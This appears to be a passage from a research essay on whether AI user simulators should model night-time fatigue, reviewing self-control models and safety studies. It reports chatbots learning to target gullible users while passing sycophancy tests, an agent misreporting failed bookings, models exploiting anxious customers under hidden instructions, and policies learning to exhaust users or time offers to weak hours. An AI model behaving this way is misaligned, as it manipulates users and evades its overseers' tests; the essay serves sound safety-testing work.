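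Regulators have begun to treat night use as a warning sign. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It objected to infinite scrolling, automatic play, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded indicators of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night, and proposed effective screen-time breaks, including at night. TikTok rejected the findings.

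The Commission's position does not depend on self-control being weaker at night. A platform can use time spent at 3 a.m. to identify children who may need help, even if the hour itself has no effect on them. This measure will also flag some teenagers who have insomnia or are on holiday. A platform could reduce these errors by counting only school nights or asking users whether they had planned to be asleep.

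### From one late night to the next

Late use may also sustain itself. A person stays up on her phone, sleeps less, has less self-control the next day and so stays up again. If this loop is strong, one late night could start a long period of susceptibility, and a policy that keeps users awake one night would make them easier to keep awake the next.

The evidence linking late phone use to short sleep is fairly good in teenagers, though the direction of the link is uncertain. In adults, the evidence comes mostly from questionnaires. In *Sleepless in Germany*, people who scored one point higher on bedtime procrastination slept about 22 minutes less a night. Most laboratory studies of how short sleep affects people the next day used a whole night without sleep, but CNN describes a milder experiment. After a week of sleeping six and a half hours a night, teenagers felt slightly more anxious and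 angry than after a week of longer sleep and, by their own and their parents' accounts, had more trouble regulating their emotions.

The least tested link in the cycle is whether a short night leads to more unwanted use the next evening. *The relationship among college students' mobile phone addiction, bedtime procrastination, and physical activity* comes closest to testing it. It surveyed the same students repeatedly and found that phone addiction predicted later bedtime procrastination, and the reverse. But it relied on questionnaire scores rather than records of consecutive nights, and rising exam stress could have increased first one and then the other.

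A rough calculation shows how strong this last link would have to be. In the JAMA Pediatrics study, falling asleep about an hour later was associated with 20 minutes less sleep. For the loop to sustain itself, losing those 20 minutes would have to make a person stay up a full hour later than planned the next night. If it caused a delay of only six minutes, the delay on the night after that would be less than a minute. A loop that weak can slightly prolong a run of late nights, but it can't explain months of them. Habit, a late body clock or an app that is equally tempting every evening would explain them better.

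Researchers could test whether lost sleep makes it harder to put a phone away the next night by paying people to go to bed an hour early on randomly chosen nights. The following afternoon, participants would state when they planned to put their phones away, and the phones would record when they did. If lost sleep does make it harder, participants should keep to their plans better after the early nights.

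Sleep loss may even weaken the loop. In Kühnel and colleagues' study, evening types went to bed closer to their intended time as the week went on, as we would expect if lost sleep eventually makes people too sleepy to stay up. Someone who slept five hours the night before may be less able to resist the next video at 9 p.m. but may still fall asleep by 10:30.

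## How a user model can represent self-control that varies

A developer who wants a simulated user's self-control to change over an evening needs a *state variable*, which is a number that describes the user's condition, an *update rule* that changes the number at each step, and a *choice rule* that turns the number into behaviour. Economists have published several such models, which differ on what weakens self-control and so predict weak moments at different points in the evening.

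### Willpower as a stock

Ozdenoren, Salant and Silverman (2012), in *Willpower and the Optimal Control of Visceral Urges*, apply the original theory of ego depletion to a person who has a limited amount of something tempting, such as free time before an exam, and has to spread it over a period. The state variable W is the willpower she has left, and it changes according to

dW/dt = −f(W, c)

Here c is how fast she consumes, and f is how fast restraint uses up willpower. If she consumes as fast as she likes, f is zero. The more she holds back, the more steeply f rises, and f may also be higher when little willpower is left. She chooses the best plan she can carry out before W reaches zero, and she can use any leftover willpower for other things, such as concentrating during the exam.

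In this model, people use no willpower resisting a temptation that is out of reach. Locking a user out of an app therefore saves willpower, but a reminder they can dismiss does not. The basic model does not restore willpower once it is used. In an extension, regular restraint builds willpower over the longer term. A simulator that covers weeks of use would also need a rule for recovery, such as restoring a fixed amount of willpower for each hour of sleep.

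Suppose the woman with the subscription offer has 9 units of willpower at 7 p.m. and has resolved to watch no videos that evening. She uses willpower at a rate f of 2(1 − c)² units an hour, where c is the share of her time she spends watching. Watching nothing uses 2 units an hour, so her willpower runs out at 11:30 p.m. She then watches without a break, and by 1 a.m. she has watched for ninety minutes and has no willpower left to refuse the offer. If she had already used 1 of the 9 units to hold back an angry reply at work, she would have started watching at 11 p.m.

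She could have used the same 9 units better by watching fifteen minutes of videos in every hour from 7 p.m. to 1 a.m. That schedule also adds up to ninety minutes, but it uses only 6.75 units and leaves 2.25 for the offer. In a simple version of their model, where f does not depend on W, Ozdenoren and colleagues prove that a steady rate is best for as long as the supply lasts. In the general version, self-control may loosen or tighten over time. A stock of willpower therefore doesn't make a late-night collapse inevitable. The collapse happens in the example because she makes a strict plan and doesn't foresee its consequences.

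The model builds on the early depletion experiments, including one in which depleted shoppers spent more of their earnings. The multi-lab studies support a noticeable effect only after half an hour or more of restraint. Kühnel and colleagues' diary study is harder to reconcile with the model, because employees delayed bedtime less on evenings when they felt low on willpower.

*Dynamics of self-control* proposes the opposite mechanism, in which repeated restraint weakens the automatic pull of instant rewards and so gives self-control "momentum". Either momentum or the muscle-building extension of the willpower model would explain why people in the *Digital Addiction* experiment kept using their apps less after the payments ended. A stock of willpower that three weeks of restraint had only drained would not explain it. Restraint could still be tiring within an evening and become easier over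 several weeks, in which case a simulator would need both rules.

### A hot mode that cues trigger

In 2004 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a model of addiction in which a person is in either a "cold" or a "hot" mode. In the cold mode she weighs the consequences of her actions, while in the hot mode she uses the drug regardless of what she had planned. Cues in her surroundings can trigger the hot mode, and they are more likely to do so the more addicted she is. Her level of addiction is the model's state variable, which rises with use and falls with abstinence. In the cold mode she can protect herself by avoiding cues.

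This model predicts a different evening for the same woman. Suppose the video app sends notifications at 8, 9, 10 and 11 p.m. and at midnight. Each has a 20% chance of triggering the hot mode, in which she watches for 45 minutes. She watches no videos on about one evening in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). The table shows an evening on which only the 9 p.m. notification triggers the hot mode.

| Time | Willpower-stock model | Hot-mode model |
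|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 p.m. | Watches nothing, and her willpower falls from 9 to 5 | Watches nothing and ignores the 8 p.m. notification |
| 9 to 9:45 p.m. | Watches nothing | Watches without a break |
| 9:45 to 11:30 p.m. | Watches nothing, and her willpower falls to zero | Watches nothing and ignores two notifications |
| 11:30 p.m. to 1 a.m. | Watches without a break | Watches nothing and ignores the midnight notification |
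| Offer at 1 a.m. | Has no willpower left to refuse | Can refuse, unless the offer is itself a cue that triggers the hot mode |

Muting notifications at 7 p.m. would have prevented the lapse in the hot-mode model but made no difference in the willpower-stock model, because she could still open the app. A policy trained on simulated users with a stock of willpower would learn to wait until late, while one trained on simulated hot-mode users would learn to send more notifications at any hour.

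The hot-mode model fits the evidence in *Digital Addiction* that use now leads to more use later, but it doesn't include tiredness. A developer could assume that a cue is more likely to trigger the hot mode in a tired person, but would need a separate experiment to test that assumption.

### A planner and an impulsive self

*A dual-self model of impulse control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) divides a person into a long-run self that plans and a short-run self that cares only about the present. The long-run self can restrain the short-run self, but doing so lowers the person's utility. Cognitive load makes this loss larger, which would explain an experiment in which people were more likely to choose cake over fruit while doing a memory task.

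Load has this effect only if the cost of restraint is convex, meaning that each further bit of restraint costs more than the last. Suppose the total cost is (L + T)², where T is the strength of the temptation and L is the load from other tasks. With no load, resisting a temptation of 2 costs 4. With a load of 1, the total is 9, but the load alone would have cost 1, so resisting adds 8. If keeping to her plan is worth 6 to the woman, she closes the app when she has no load but keeps watching when the load is 1. If the cost were 2(L + T), resisting would add 4 in both cases, so load would not matter. Fudenberg and Levine confirm in a later paper, *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, that they had used the evidence on load to argue for a convex cost.

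In this simple version, the state variable is the current load, so self-control recovers as soon as the second task ends. That fits distraction better than fatigue. To represent an effect that outlasts the task, Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, add a cognitive resource whose level depends on how much self-control the person has recently used and determines how hard further restraint is.

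They also find that the standard model's predictions depend too much on when people make decisions and on whether there are idle periods in between. A simulator based on that model could have the same problem. A developer who changed the time step from one minute to one video might unintentionally change how much self-control a simulated user has. The problem disappears if the short-run self cares a little about the future.

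### Effort that becomes more costly

The effort-cost account of fatigue does not need a stock of willpower. Its state variable is k, the cost of one unit of effort. A simple update rule is

k(next) = k + a × effort − b × (k − k₀)

where k₀ is the cost when the person is rested, a is how quickly work tires her, and b is how quickly she recovers. She makes an effort only if the benefit exceeds its cost. The rational-inattention formula for tired choices is a version of this idea in which the effort goes into examining the options.

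Suppose stopping is worth 3 to the woman and takes one unit of effort because the next video starts automatically. If k is 2 at 7 p.m. and 4 at 1 a.m., she stops at 7 but keeps watching at 1. If the app made her search for each new video, continuing would take effort too, and the same rise in k could make her stop sooner.

The account fits the shift towards small, easy rewards in Wiehler and colleagues' day-long experiments, and the gap between attitudes and actions that Itzchakov and colleagues found in depleted students. A single k may not be enough to represent the two forms of fatigue that Müller and colleagues inferred. As in the studies of tired doctors, the account can explain almost any behaviour if developers decide which option takes less effort only after seeing what the user did.

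All four models are about temptation or effort, and none represents how a distracted person comes to believe a weak argument. A simulator of persuasion would need another variable for that, such as the number of counterarguments the user produces.

### What "fatigue" means in existing simulators

In the survey by Lin and colleagues, simulated users accounted for 13.3% of the papers on recommenders built with language-model agents in 2024 and 24.7% in 2025. The survey lists the calibration of simulated users among the field's unresolved problems. Several simulators include a variable for fatigue or depletion, but it does not behave like weakened self-control.

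Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model how an app could keep users coming back by sometimes suggesting a break. Their model has two state variables, the visit rate λ and the user's interest z, which lies between 0 and 1:

λ(next) = λ(1 − α + βz)

z(next) = z(1 + γ(1 − z) − δλ)

Good recommendations (a high β) make visits more frequent as long as interest is high. Otherwise visits decline at the rate α. Each visit uses up an amount of interest that depends on δ, and interest recovers at a speed set by γ. Ecologists use equations of this kind for predators and prey, since too many predators deplete the prey they depend on. During a break, β and δ are zero, so the visit rate falls but interest recovers.

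The steady visit rate follows from the continuous-time version of the equations. If q is the share of visits at which the app recommends something and does not suggest a break, the rate is

λ* = (γ/δ) × [1/q − α/(βq²)]

With β = 4α, the steady rate of visits is 0.75 × γ/δ if the app never suggests a break and γ/δ if it suggests one at half of all visits, an increase of a third. But the rate of visits at which the user sees a recommendation falls from 0.75 × γ/δ to 0.5 × γ/δ, so she comes back more often but consumes less. Breaks increase visits only if β is more than twice α.

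Saig and Rosenfeld write that long use drains mental resources such as self-control and can lead to ego depletion, and they cite the disputed study of parole judges as support for taking breaks. But the user in their model visits less often when z is low, while someone whose self-control is depleted should find it harder to stay away. To represent that, a low z would have to increase visits. Use and depletion would then reinforce each other until something outside the model, such as sleep, ended the session. They tested their method on simulated users based on two real datasets and designed to capture the essence of the model, so its success doesn't show that people's interest follows these equations.

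*SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) uses a language model, with no equation, to set each simulated user's fatigue. Each user has an age, a personality, a job and a memory of past ratings, and sees four items per page. Before each action, the model estimates the user's satisfaction, generates a fatigue level and an emotion, and then chooses whether to click on an item, change pages or exit. Another step prompts the model to question its choice, for example by checking whether tiredness makes the action less appealing.

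In SimUSER, fatigue mainly makes simulated users leave, and Bougie and Watanabe added the questioning step partly to prevent "premature exits". They report that estimating tiredness and emotion made the simulated users much more believable, but they give no figures. They had another language model, GPT-4o, judge believability, and it rated SimUSER's film viewers 4.41 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.04 for an earlier simulator. Because GPT-4o was trained on similar text, its ratings may reflect the same assumptions about how tired people behave as the simulation does.

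SimUSER as a whole has better support. Across 55 real tests of food recommendations, its estimates were closer to the actual results than those of two other simulators. When Bougie and Watanabe used it to choose a recommender's settings, real users left at page 3.87 on average, up from 3.21. These results show that SimUSER can predict how long people browse, but not that its fatigue levels are realistic.

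PsyBer-Agent, by Zhang and colleagues, does have an equation. It describes each user with three numbers between 0 and 1 for cognitive reserve, emotional satisfaction and *self-congruence*, which is how well the items fit the user's sense of who she is. The cognitive reserve C changes after each item:

C(next) = C + 0.35 × (A − F)

Attractiveness (A) is the average of the item's novelty and its distance from the user's usual taste. Fatigue (F) is the average of the item's complexity and its similarity to recent items. Suppose C is 0.6 and every video has a complexity of 0.3. A video much like the last few (novelty 0.1, distance 0.1, similarity 0.9) lowers C to 0.425. An unusual one (novelty 0.9, distance 0.5, similarity 0.1) brings it back to 0.6, and two more like that raise it to 0.95. After ninety minutes of varied videos, the simulated woman would have a full reserve at 1 a.m., no matter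 how long she had been awake.

The simulated user also cannot leave, because at each step it can only pick an item or skip to the next page. The model therefore cannot represent someone who tries to stop and fails.

Calibration against real logs doesn't show that these states are realistic, because the logs record clicks but not how people felt. Zhang and colleagues ran the logged clicks through their own fixed equations, treated the resulting states as a reference, and trained a policy to imitate the logged users' choices. They state that this does not establish psychological validity. The states improve predictions a little, since removing them lowered decision accuracy from 28.0% to 24.5%. But accuracy was almost the same when fatigue depended mostly on complexity (27.5%) as when it depended mostly on repetition (28.1%), so the clicks contained little information about what tires people.

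PsyBer-Agent also becomes less realistic in long sessions. Its main score fell by 19% when Zhang and colleagues lengthened runs from 20 steps to 50, and by 55% at 100 steps. Simulating ninety minutes of half-minute videos would take 180 steps.

### Bored, or unable to stop?

In all three simulators, "fatigue" or depletion is closer to boredom than to a loss of self-control. The difference matters because boredom shortens a session, while weak self-control lengthens it. After each video, a user leaves if she wants to stop and manages to:

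P(leaves) = P(wants to stop) × P(manages to stop, if she wants to)

Suppose these probabilities change over the evening as follows.

| Time | Wants to stop after a video | Manages to stop, if she wants to | Leaves after a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 p.m. | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 1 a.m. | 50% | 40% | 20% |

Her sessions are equally long at both hours, so a log of session lengths would show no change. But at 1 a.m., 30% of the videos end with her wanting to stop but continuing. A simulator could match the log perfectly with a user who is never bored and always in control. To separate the two probabilities, researchers need to know what people intended, for example from planned bedtimes or limits set in advance.

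### Asking a language model to play a tired person

Instead of using the equations, a developer could tell a language model that it is 1 a.m. and the user is exhausted. The result might be convincing, but the model may make the user give in because tired people do so in the text it learned from, whether or not real users would. For many years, books and articles described willpower as a fuel that runs out, and the story of the hungry judges is far better known than the null result from Swedish nurses.

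The prompt can also give away the hypothesis. Researchers try not to tell participants in a depletion experiment what result they expect, but a prompt that mentions exhaustion just before an offer cues the model to act tired when it responds. SimUSER's question about whether tiredness reduces the appeal of an action carries a similar risk because it suggests an answer.

Comparisons with human experiments suggest that language models often exaggerate effects. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments, and the predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. That correlation is high, but it would be the same if every prediction were three times too large. Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou (2024) compared the sizes of effects when they repeated 154 published experiments with GPT-4. It reproduced about three-quarters of the main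 effects, but most of its effects were above the range consistent with the original results. It also often produced significant effects where the original studies had found none. Neither study focused on tiredness, and newer models may do better.

Simulated effects can also look too large if simulated people are too alike, because d is measured in standard deviations. Suppose fatigue raises willingness to buy by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. If real people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, d is 0.2. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same shift gives a d of 0.6, about the size of the ego-depletion effect in the 2010 meta-analysis.

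Researchers could use the multi-lab studies to check for this by describing one of the short first tasks to simulated participants and measuring how they do on the second. An effect near 0.6 would match the older literature, while one below 0.1 would match the replications, which tested thousands of people. Less famous findings would be a harder test. For example, a simulated employee should delay bedtime less on a depleted evening, as the employees in Kühnel and colleagues' study did. The test is only fair if the language model has not already learned the result from its training text.

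Developers can also keep the user's state out of the prompt by using an equation to set the chance that a rested or tired user accepts an offer. The language model would then only write the user's reply.

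## Whether user simulators should include it

If an equation sets the chance that a simulated user accepts an offer, the developer has to decide whether tiredness should raise that chance. Nobody has measured how much tiredness changes real people's answers to an AI system, so any size chosen for this effect is a guess, including zero. How much a wrong guess matters depends on whether the developer plans to release the policy trained in simulation to real people or only wants to find out what a policy would learn.

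### From gullible users to tired ones

In a 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes only in the gullible 2% of its simulated users. It did this even when the researchers did not tell it which users were gullible, so subtler differences in their backgrounds were enough. The time of day is a much simpler cue. If tired users rewarded a chatbot differently, it could learn to behave differently late at night.

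The chatbot scored about the same before and after training on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so these tests did not reveal the targeting. A chatbot that misbehaved only after midnight could also pass them if the test questions gave no hint of the hour. Filtering the training data did not reliably fix the problem. When another model removed harmful conversations, a booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

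A similar kind of feedback contributed to a public failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Small trials with real users had looked good before the release, but they relied on aggregate measures, which can hide behaviour that affects few users or occurs during only a few hours. OpenAI does not report that the model treated tired users differently, so the case supports the worry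 about user feedback more than the worry about timing.

Training a model to persuade simulated people can also make it more persuasive to real ones. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. One model's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version in about 56% of simulated comparisons. Real people chose its pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, also 56%. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The simulated customers had fixed biographies, so the model could learn what persuades people in general but not when to approach them.

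*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes temporary states in its simulated customers. The researchers gave 15 language models 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, and recorded which option each model recommended. They then told the model, in instructions hidden from the customer, to promote the other option. Some simulated customers wrote that they felt very anxious and could not think straight, while others wrote that they felt calm and could take their time. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased how often models used the customer's situation as sales pressure, and the increase was 6.7 percentage points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. Twelve of the 15 models exploited either distress or money worries in this way. One of the exceptions, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the option in at most 2.1% of its replies, so developers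 can apparently prevent this behaviour.

Anxiety of this kind is temporary, like tiredness, so the study comes closer to testing temporary susceptibility than the experiment with gullible users does. But the customers told the models they were anxious, and the models followed an instruction instead of learning from reward. Jiang and colleagues also measured only what the models wrote, not whether customers would comply. None of these studies shows a policy that learned to wait until someone was tired.

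### What a user who never tires leaves out

Many simulators could not reveal a policy that times its requests. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated 25,000 shoppers over 15 rounds of recommendations. Each shopper had a profile, a memory of earlier choices and a periodic summary of their own habits. In every round, each shopper picked one item from a list. The simulation included neither time of day nor fatigue. This was reasonable for studying whether recommendations narrow over time, but the simulation could not reveal such a policy.

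Developers sometimes leave out the time of day even when their data include it. The logs that Zhang and colleagues used for PsyBer-Agent record when each interaction took place, but the equations for the user's state do not include that information.

Deployed systems, however, have access to the time of day. The notification systems of Kuaishou and Douyin already use it to decide when to contact each user. A policy could therefore behave well in a simulator that doesn't model the time of day, then learn through continued training on live users that late requests succeed more often. This is the main argument for including the state.

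The timing would also be hard to detect after release, because an offer at 1 a.m. may look ordinary. An investigator would need many records of the same users at different hours to see that the policy had held the offer back. In a simulator, a tester can run the same user at 10 a.m. and at 1 a.m. with everything else identical.

A sceptic can reply that this comparison requires a time of day but no theory of fatigue. Jiang and colleagues changed one sentence in the customer's message and compared the models' replies, without simulating any customer's decision. A tester could likewise change the hour, or add that the user is exhausted, and see whether the policy responds differently. This would expose a policy that had already learned from real users to target tired people, whether or not tired people are easier to persuade.

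The sceptic is right about finished policies. But to show what a training method would teach a policy, a simulator needs users who respond differently when they are tired, not just a clock, because the policy learns to time its requests only if timing earns it more reward.

Simulated conversations with tired users could also help to train detectors. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to recognise replies that exploit a customer's situation. When the training examples covered all four situations in the study, the detectors ranked an exploitative reply above another sales reply 84% of the time. For a situation missing from the training examples, this fell to 73%. Tiredness was not among the four situations, so these detectors might miss some attempts to exploit it.

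### When waiting until night pays

Suppose a policy can make only one request of a user, and the request succeeds 20% of the time during the day. The policy can instead wait until night, but there is only a 70% chance that the user will return. If she is as hard to persuade at night as during the day, waiting succeeds 14% of the time (0.7 × 20%), so the policy should ask during the day.

We can add an effect of size d to a success rate by converting both to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 20% has odds of 0.25, so its log-odds are −1.39. Multiplying d by 1.81 converts it to a change in log-odds, because the logistic distribution, the bell-shaped curve underlying log-odds, has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. An effect of d = 0.33 therefore adds 0.60, raising the log-odds to −0.79 and the success rate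 to 31%.

| Effect of night, d | Success at night, if she returns | Success if the policy waits | Chance of return above which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14% | Waiting never pays |
| 0.06 | 22% | 15% | 92% |
| 0.33 | 31% | 22% | 64% |
| 0.62 | 43% | 30% | 46% |

The three positive values come from the multi-lab study by Vohs and colleagues, the middle of the 2025 multi-lab result, and the 2010 meta-analysis of ego depletion. The policy learns to ask by day with the first value and to wait with the other two. Waiting raises its success rate by only two percentage points with the second value, but by half with the third.

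More generally, if p is the daytime success rate and r is the chance that the user returns, waiting pays when

d > ln[(1 − p)/(r − p)]/1.81

as long as r is greater than p. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.7, the threshold is about 0.26.

None of the multi-lab studies included a persuasive message, so applying a laboratory effect size (d) to persuasion is an assumption. The effect of tiredness on how people respond to a real request could be larger, smaller, zero or even negative. In Martin and Martin's experiment, people changed their attitudes less at their off-peak hours.

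The chance that users return at night matters as much as d. If 95% of them came back, the threshold would fall to about 0.04, and an effect of 0.06 would make waiting worthwhile. An app that people open both at lunch and in bed loses almost nothing by waiting, so a tiny effect could change its policy. The example also assumes the app can make only one request. If it could ask by day and again at night without annoying anyone, it would do both.

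### Learning to wear users out

Critics of including fatigue can point out that simulators still get more basic things wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people doing 165 customer-service tasks with 31 simulated users. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to real people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated users were too cooperative and seldom showed realistic frustration. The index covers how users write, share information, ask for clarification, react to errors and rate the assistant, but not the time of day or tiredness.

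If simulated users accept requests too readily, a test of timing can give the wrong result even when the fatigue effect is right. Suppose simulated users accept 40% of daytime requests and real users accept 20%, with a 70% chance of return in both cases. The fatigue effect above which waiting is worthwhile is then 0.38 in the simulator but 0.26 with real people. With an effect of 0.33, waiting would be worthwhile only with real people, so the test would miss the danger.

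Success in simulation doesn't always carry over to people, either. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a language model playing the user, and another with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. The first assistant earned more reward during training, but in a test with 283 people, they preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the second assistant to the untrained version 58% of the time. The sales pitches in El and Zou's study did carry over from a role-played audience to people, perhaps because a pitch is a single message and needs no realistic conversation. A strategy of waiting for the right moment depends on how users behave over many hours, which is harder to simulate than a reaction to one pitch.

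A depletion meter, meaning a variable for remaining willpower that falls with use, carries a further risk. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit the artifacts of a poorly calibrated simulator and be rated well by it without doing the task well. With a meter, the policy can make simulated users tired instead of only finding those who already are.

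Suppose the policy can either make its request at once, with a 20% chance of success, or first show an hour of demanding content that empties the meter. One user in ten leaves during that hour. If an empty meter has an effect of d = 0.33 in the simulator, the second plan succeeds there 28% of the time (0.9 × 31%), so the policy learns to wear people out. If depletion has no effect on real people, the plan succeeds only 18% of the time after release. The company loses sales and wastes an hour of its users' evening.

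This kind of planning is technically possible. *Recommendation World Models for Future-State Control* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses lists of recommendations partly by their predicted effect on the user's later state. Its targets include a particular mix of topics, and it keeps the ordinary list if no alternative meets its conditions. The researchers tested it only on logs and in a simulator. If a developer added depletion to the predicted state and rewarded the program for accepted offers, a similar program could choose lists to tire the user.

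Supporters can answer that this is a reason not to release a policy trained on simulated depletion, but that safety tests can still simulate it. A test in which the policy learns to exhaust users is useful because it shows what the training method would do if depletion worked as the simulator assumes.

The answer is sound as long as people remember the assumption. But a report that an AI system "learned to exhaust its users" will probably spread more widely than the fact that the researchers designed the simulator so that exhausting users helped the system succeed.

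Critics may also think that developers have more urgent things to test. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which chatbots advised real people while secretly trying to steer them. The steering multiplied people's odds of picking the worse option by five to eight, but they still considered the chatbots helpful. On the scale of the timing example, that is a d of about 0.9 to 1.15, well above even the 2010 estimate for ego depletion. A developer with time for only one test should probably test for hidden objectives, regardless of the time of day. But the two effects could add up. An effect of d = 0.33 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, even if something else has already raised them.

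### A map of weak hours

A well-calibrated simulator would estimate when different users are easiest to persuade. A safety tester could use these estimates to check a policy, but a seller could also use them to time sales pitches. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges a related danger in the approach it recommends. A model that learns a person's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could identify the arguments and appeals most likely to overcome her resistance. It could also gradually shift what she wants in a profitable direction. If the model could also estimate when she is easiest to persuade, it could choose the best time to try.

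Large platforms don't need anyone to publish such a map, because they can send offers at random hours and count the acceptances. A company needs about 8,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptances from 20% to 22%, as in the example with d = 0.06. An app with millions of users could reach that number in a day. Publication would make more difference to small sellers and scammers, who lack the traffic to run the test. It would also help regulators and independent researchers, for the same reason.

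How much a model of fatigue would help a scammer depends on its level of detail. An average effect for all adults adds little to the common belief that tired people are easy targets. A model that predicts each person's weakest hour from their phone records would be much more useful to a scammer. Developers can publish the average and leave the individual predictions out of the release. Safety testers would lose little, because they need to know whether a policy exploits weak hours in general, and they can test that on invented users with invented weak hours.

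Each experiment that makes a simulator more accurate also makes it easier to misuse for targeting. A simulator that uses a range of assumed effects gives a seller no new information, because it reveals nothing about real people.

### Testing a range of effects

Developers can include fatigue without settling on one effect size. They can treat d as unknown and train a policy at each of several values, such as −0.2, 0, 0.06, 0.33 and 0.62. The range must include zero because the true effect may be zero. In the timing example, this would show that the policy starts to wait for night when d exceeds about 0.26. Readers could then judge whether an effect of that size is plausible, and revise their judgement when new evidence appears.

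Each value of the effect needs its own training run. Suppose a developer instead tries to express uncertainty by mixing four equal groups of users in one run, with effects of 0, 0.06, 0.33 and 0.62, and the policy can't tell the groups apart. On average, waiting succeeds 20.4% of the time, slightly more often than asking by day. The policy therefore learns to wait for everyone, although waiting helps with only half of the users.

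Developers can also replace the depletion meter with things that they can measure. A simple version is

log-odds of accepting = u + b₁ × night + b₂ × hours in the session + b₃ × hours of sleep lost

The trait u is the person's usual readiness to accept, and "night" is 1 at night and 0 by day. Each b is the effect of one condition and can be positive, zero or negative. For an effect size d at night, b₁ is 1.81 × d. A researcher can compare each term with data on real people, whereas no phone or questionnaire measures the level of a willpower stock. The formula also has separate terms for conditions that peak at different times.

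Measured conditions tend to occur together because long sessions often end late and shorten sleep. Ordinary logs therefore can't show which condition matters. A policy can also influence some of these conditions by prolonging a session and reducing the user's sleep, but a tester can measure both effects in minutes and compare them with what happens in real apps.

Simulated chatbot conversations may also be too short for session length to matter. Suh and colleagues capped each conversation at five user messages. Williams and colleagues used one or two exchanges in their main experiments. When they tried up to ten, training became so unstable that harmful behaviour did not increase much further. Time of day is the easiest condition to add, because a developer can set it at the start of even a one-message conversation.

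Developers can test whether a policy uses the time of day by running an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component and compares the results. They train the policy with and without time information, both on simulated users who are more persuadable at night and on simulated users who are not.

| | Policy can see the hour | Policy cannot see the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Night has no effect | If the policy still favours night, something else in the simulator rewards it | Baseline for comparison |
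| Night makes users easier to persuade | The policy favours night if the effect is large enough | If the policy still favours night, it is inferring the hour from something else, such as session length |

The lower right cell matters for any company that plans to solve the problem by hiding the clock from the policy. This won't work if the policy can infer the hour from how long a user has been watching or what she is asking about. Hiding the clock would also make some courtesies harder, such as not waking people with notifications.

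Another easy check is to test a policy on simulators it did not train with. Suh and colleagues found that their assistants trained with role-played users did much worse with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with role-played users. The results with real people followed the same pattern. A developer could train a policy on simulated users with a stock of willpower, then test it on ones whose lapses depend on cues or who have no fatigue at all. If the policy's advantage disappears, it has probably learned a quirk of one model. But if every simulator contains the same popular belief about tired people, the policy will do well in all of them and the check won't reveal the problem.

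### Tired, or just free to answer?

A policy may learn to favour night even if nobody's resistance weakens, because people are more often alone in the evening and have more time to read. Suppose the woman with the subscription offer accepts 30% of the offers she has time to read and none of the others. By day she has time to read two-thirds of them, so 20% succeed. At night she has time to read them all, so 30% succeed. If there is a 70% chance that she returns at night, waiting succeeds 21% of the time, so the policy waits because that is higher than the 20% daytime rate.

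The policy has learned to make the offer at an hour when the woman can consider it properly, and she may prefer to receive it then. Someone who saw only the success rates would calculate an effect of d = 0.30 and might mistakenly blame fatigue. A simulator therefore needs a separate variable for free time, or it will attribute the effect of an empty evening to weak self-control. Testers should also be slow to call a policy manipulative just because it makes offers late in the day.

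Only experiments with people can settle how much of the difference is due to fatigue. Researchers could adapt the experiment suggested in the section on time of day, in which the same people receive offers at randomly chosen times. To make free time more equal, they could pay participants to set aside ten minutes for each offer, day or night. The next afternoon, everyone who had accepted an offer would have to confirm or cancel. If people cancelled night-time decisions more often than daytime ones, that would suggest the late hour had impaired their judgement. If they confirmed both equally often, convenience would be the better explanation.

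*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a design that such work could follow. Its experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and how participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study had 10,101 participants and found that how often a model uses these tactics does not reliably predict how well they work. Counting manipulative messages sent at 1 a.m. in a simulator would therefore be a poor measure of the harm they do.

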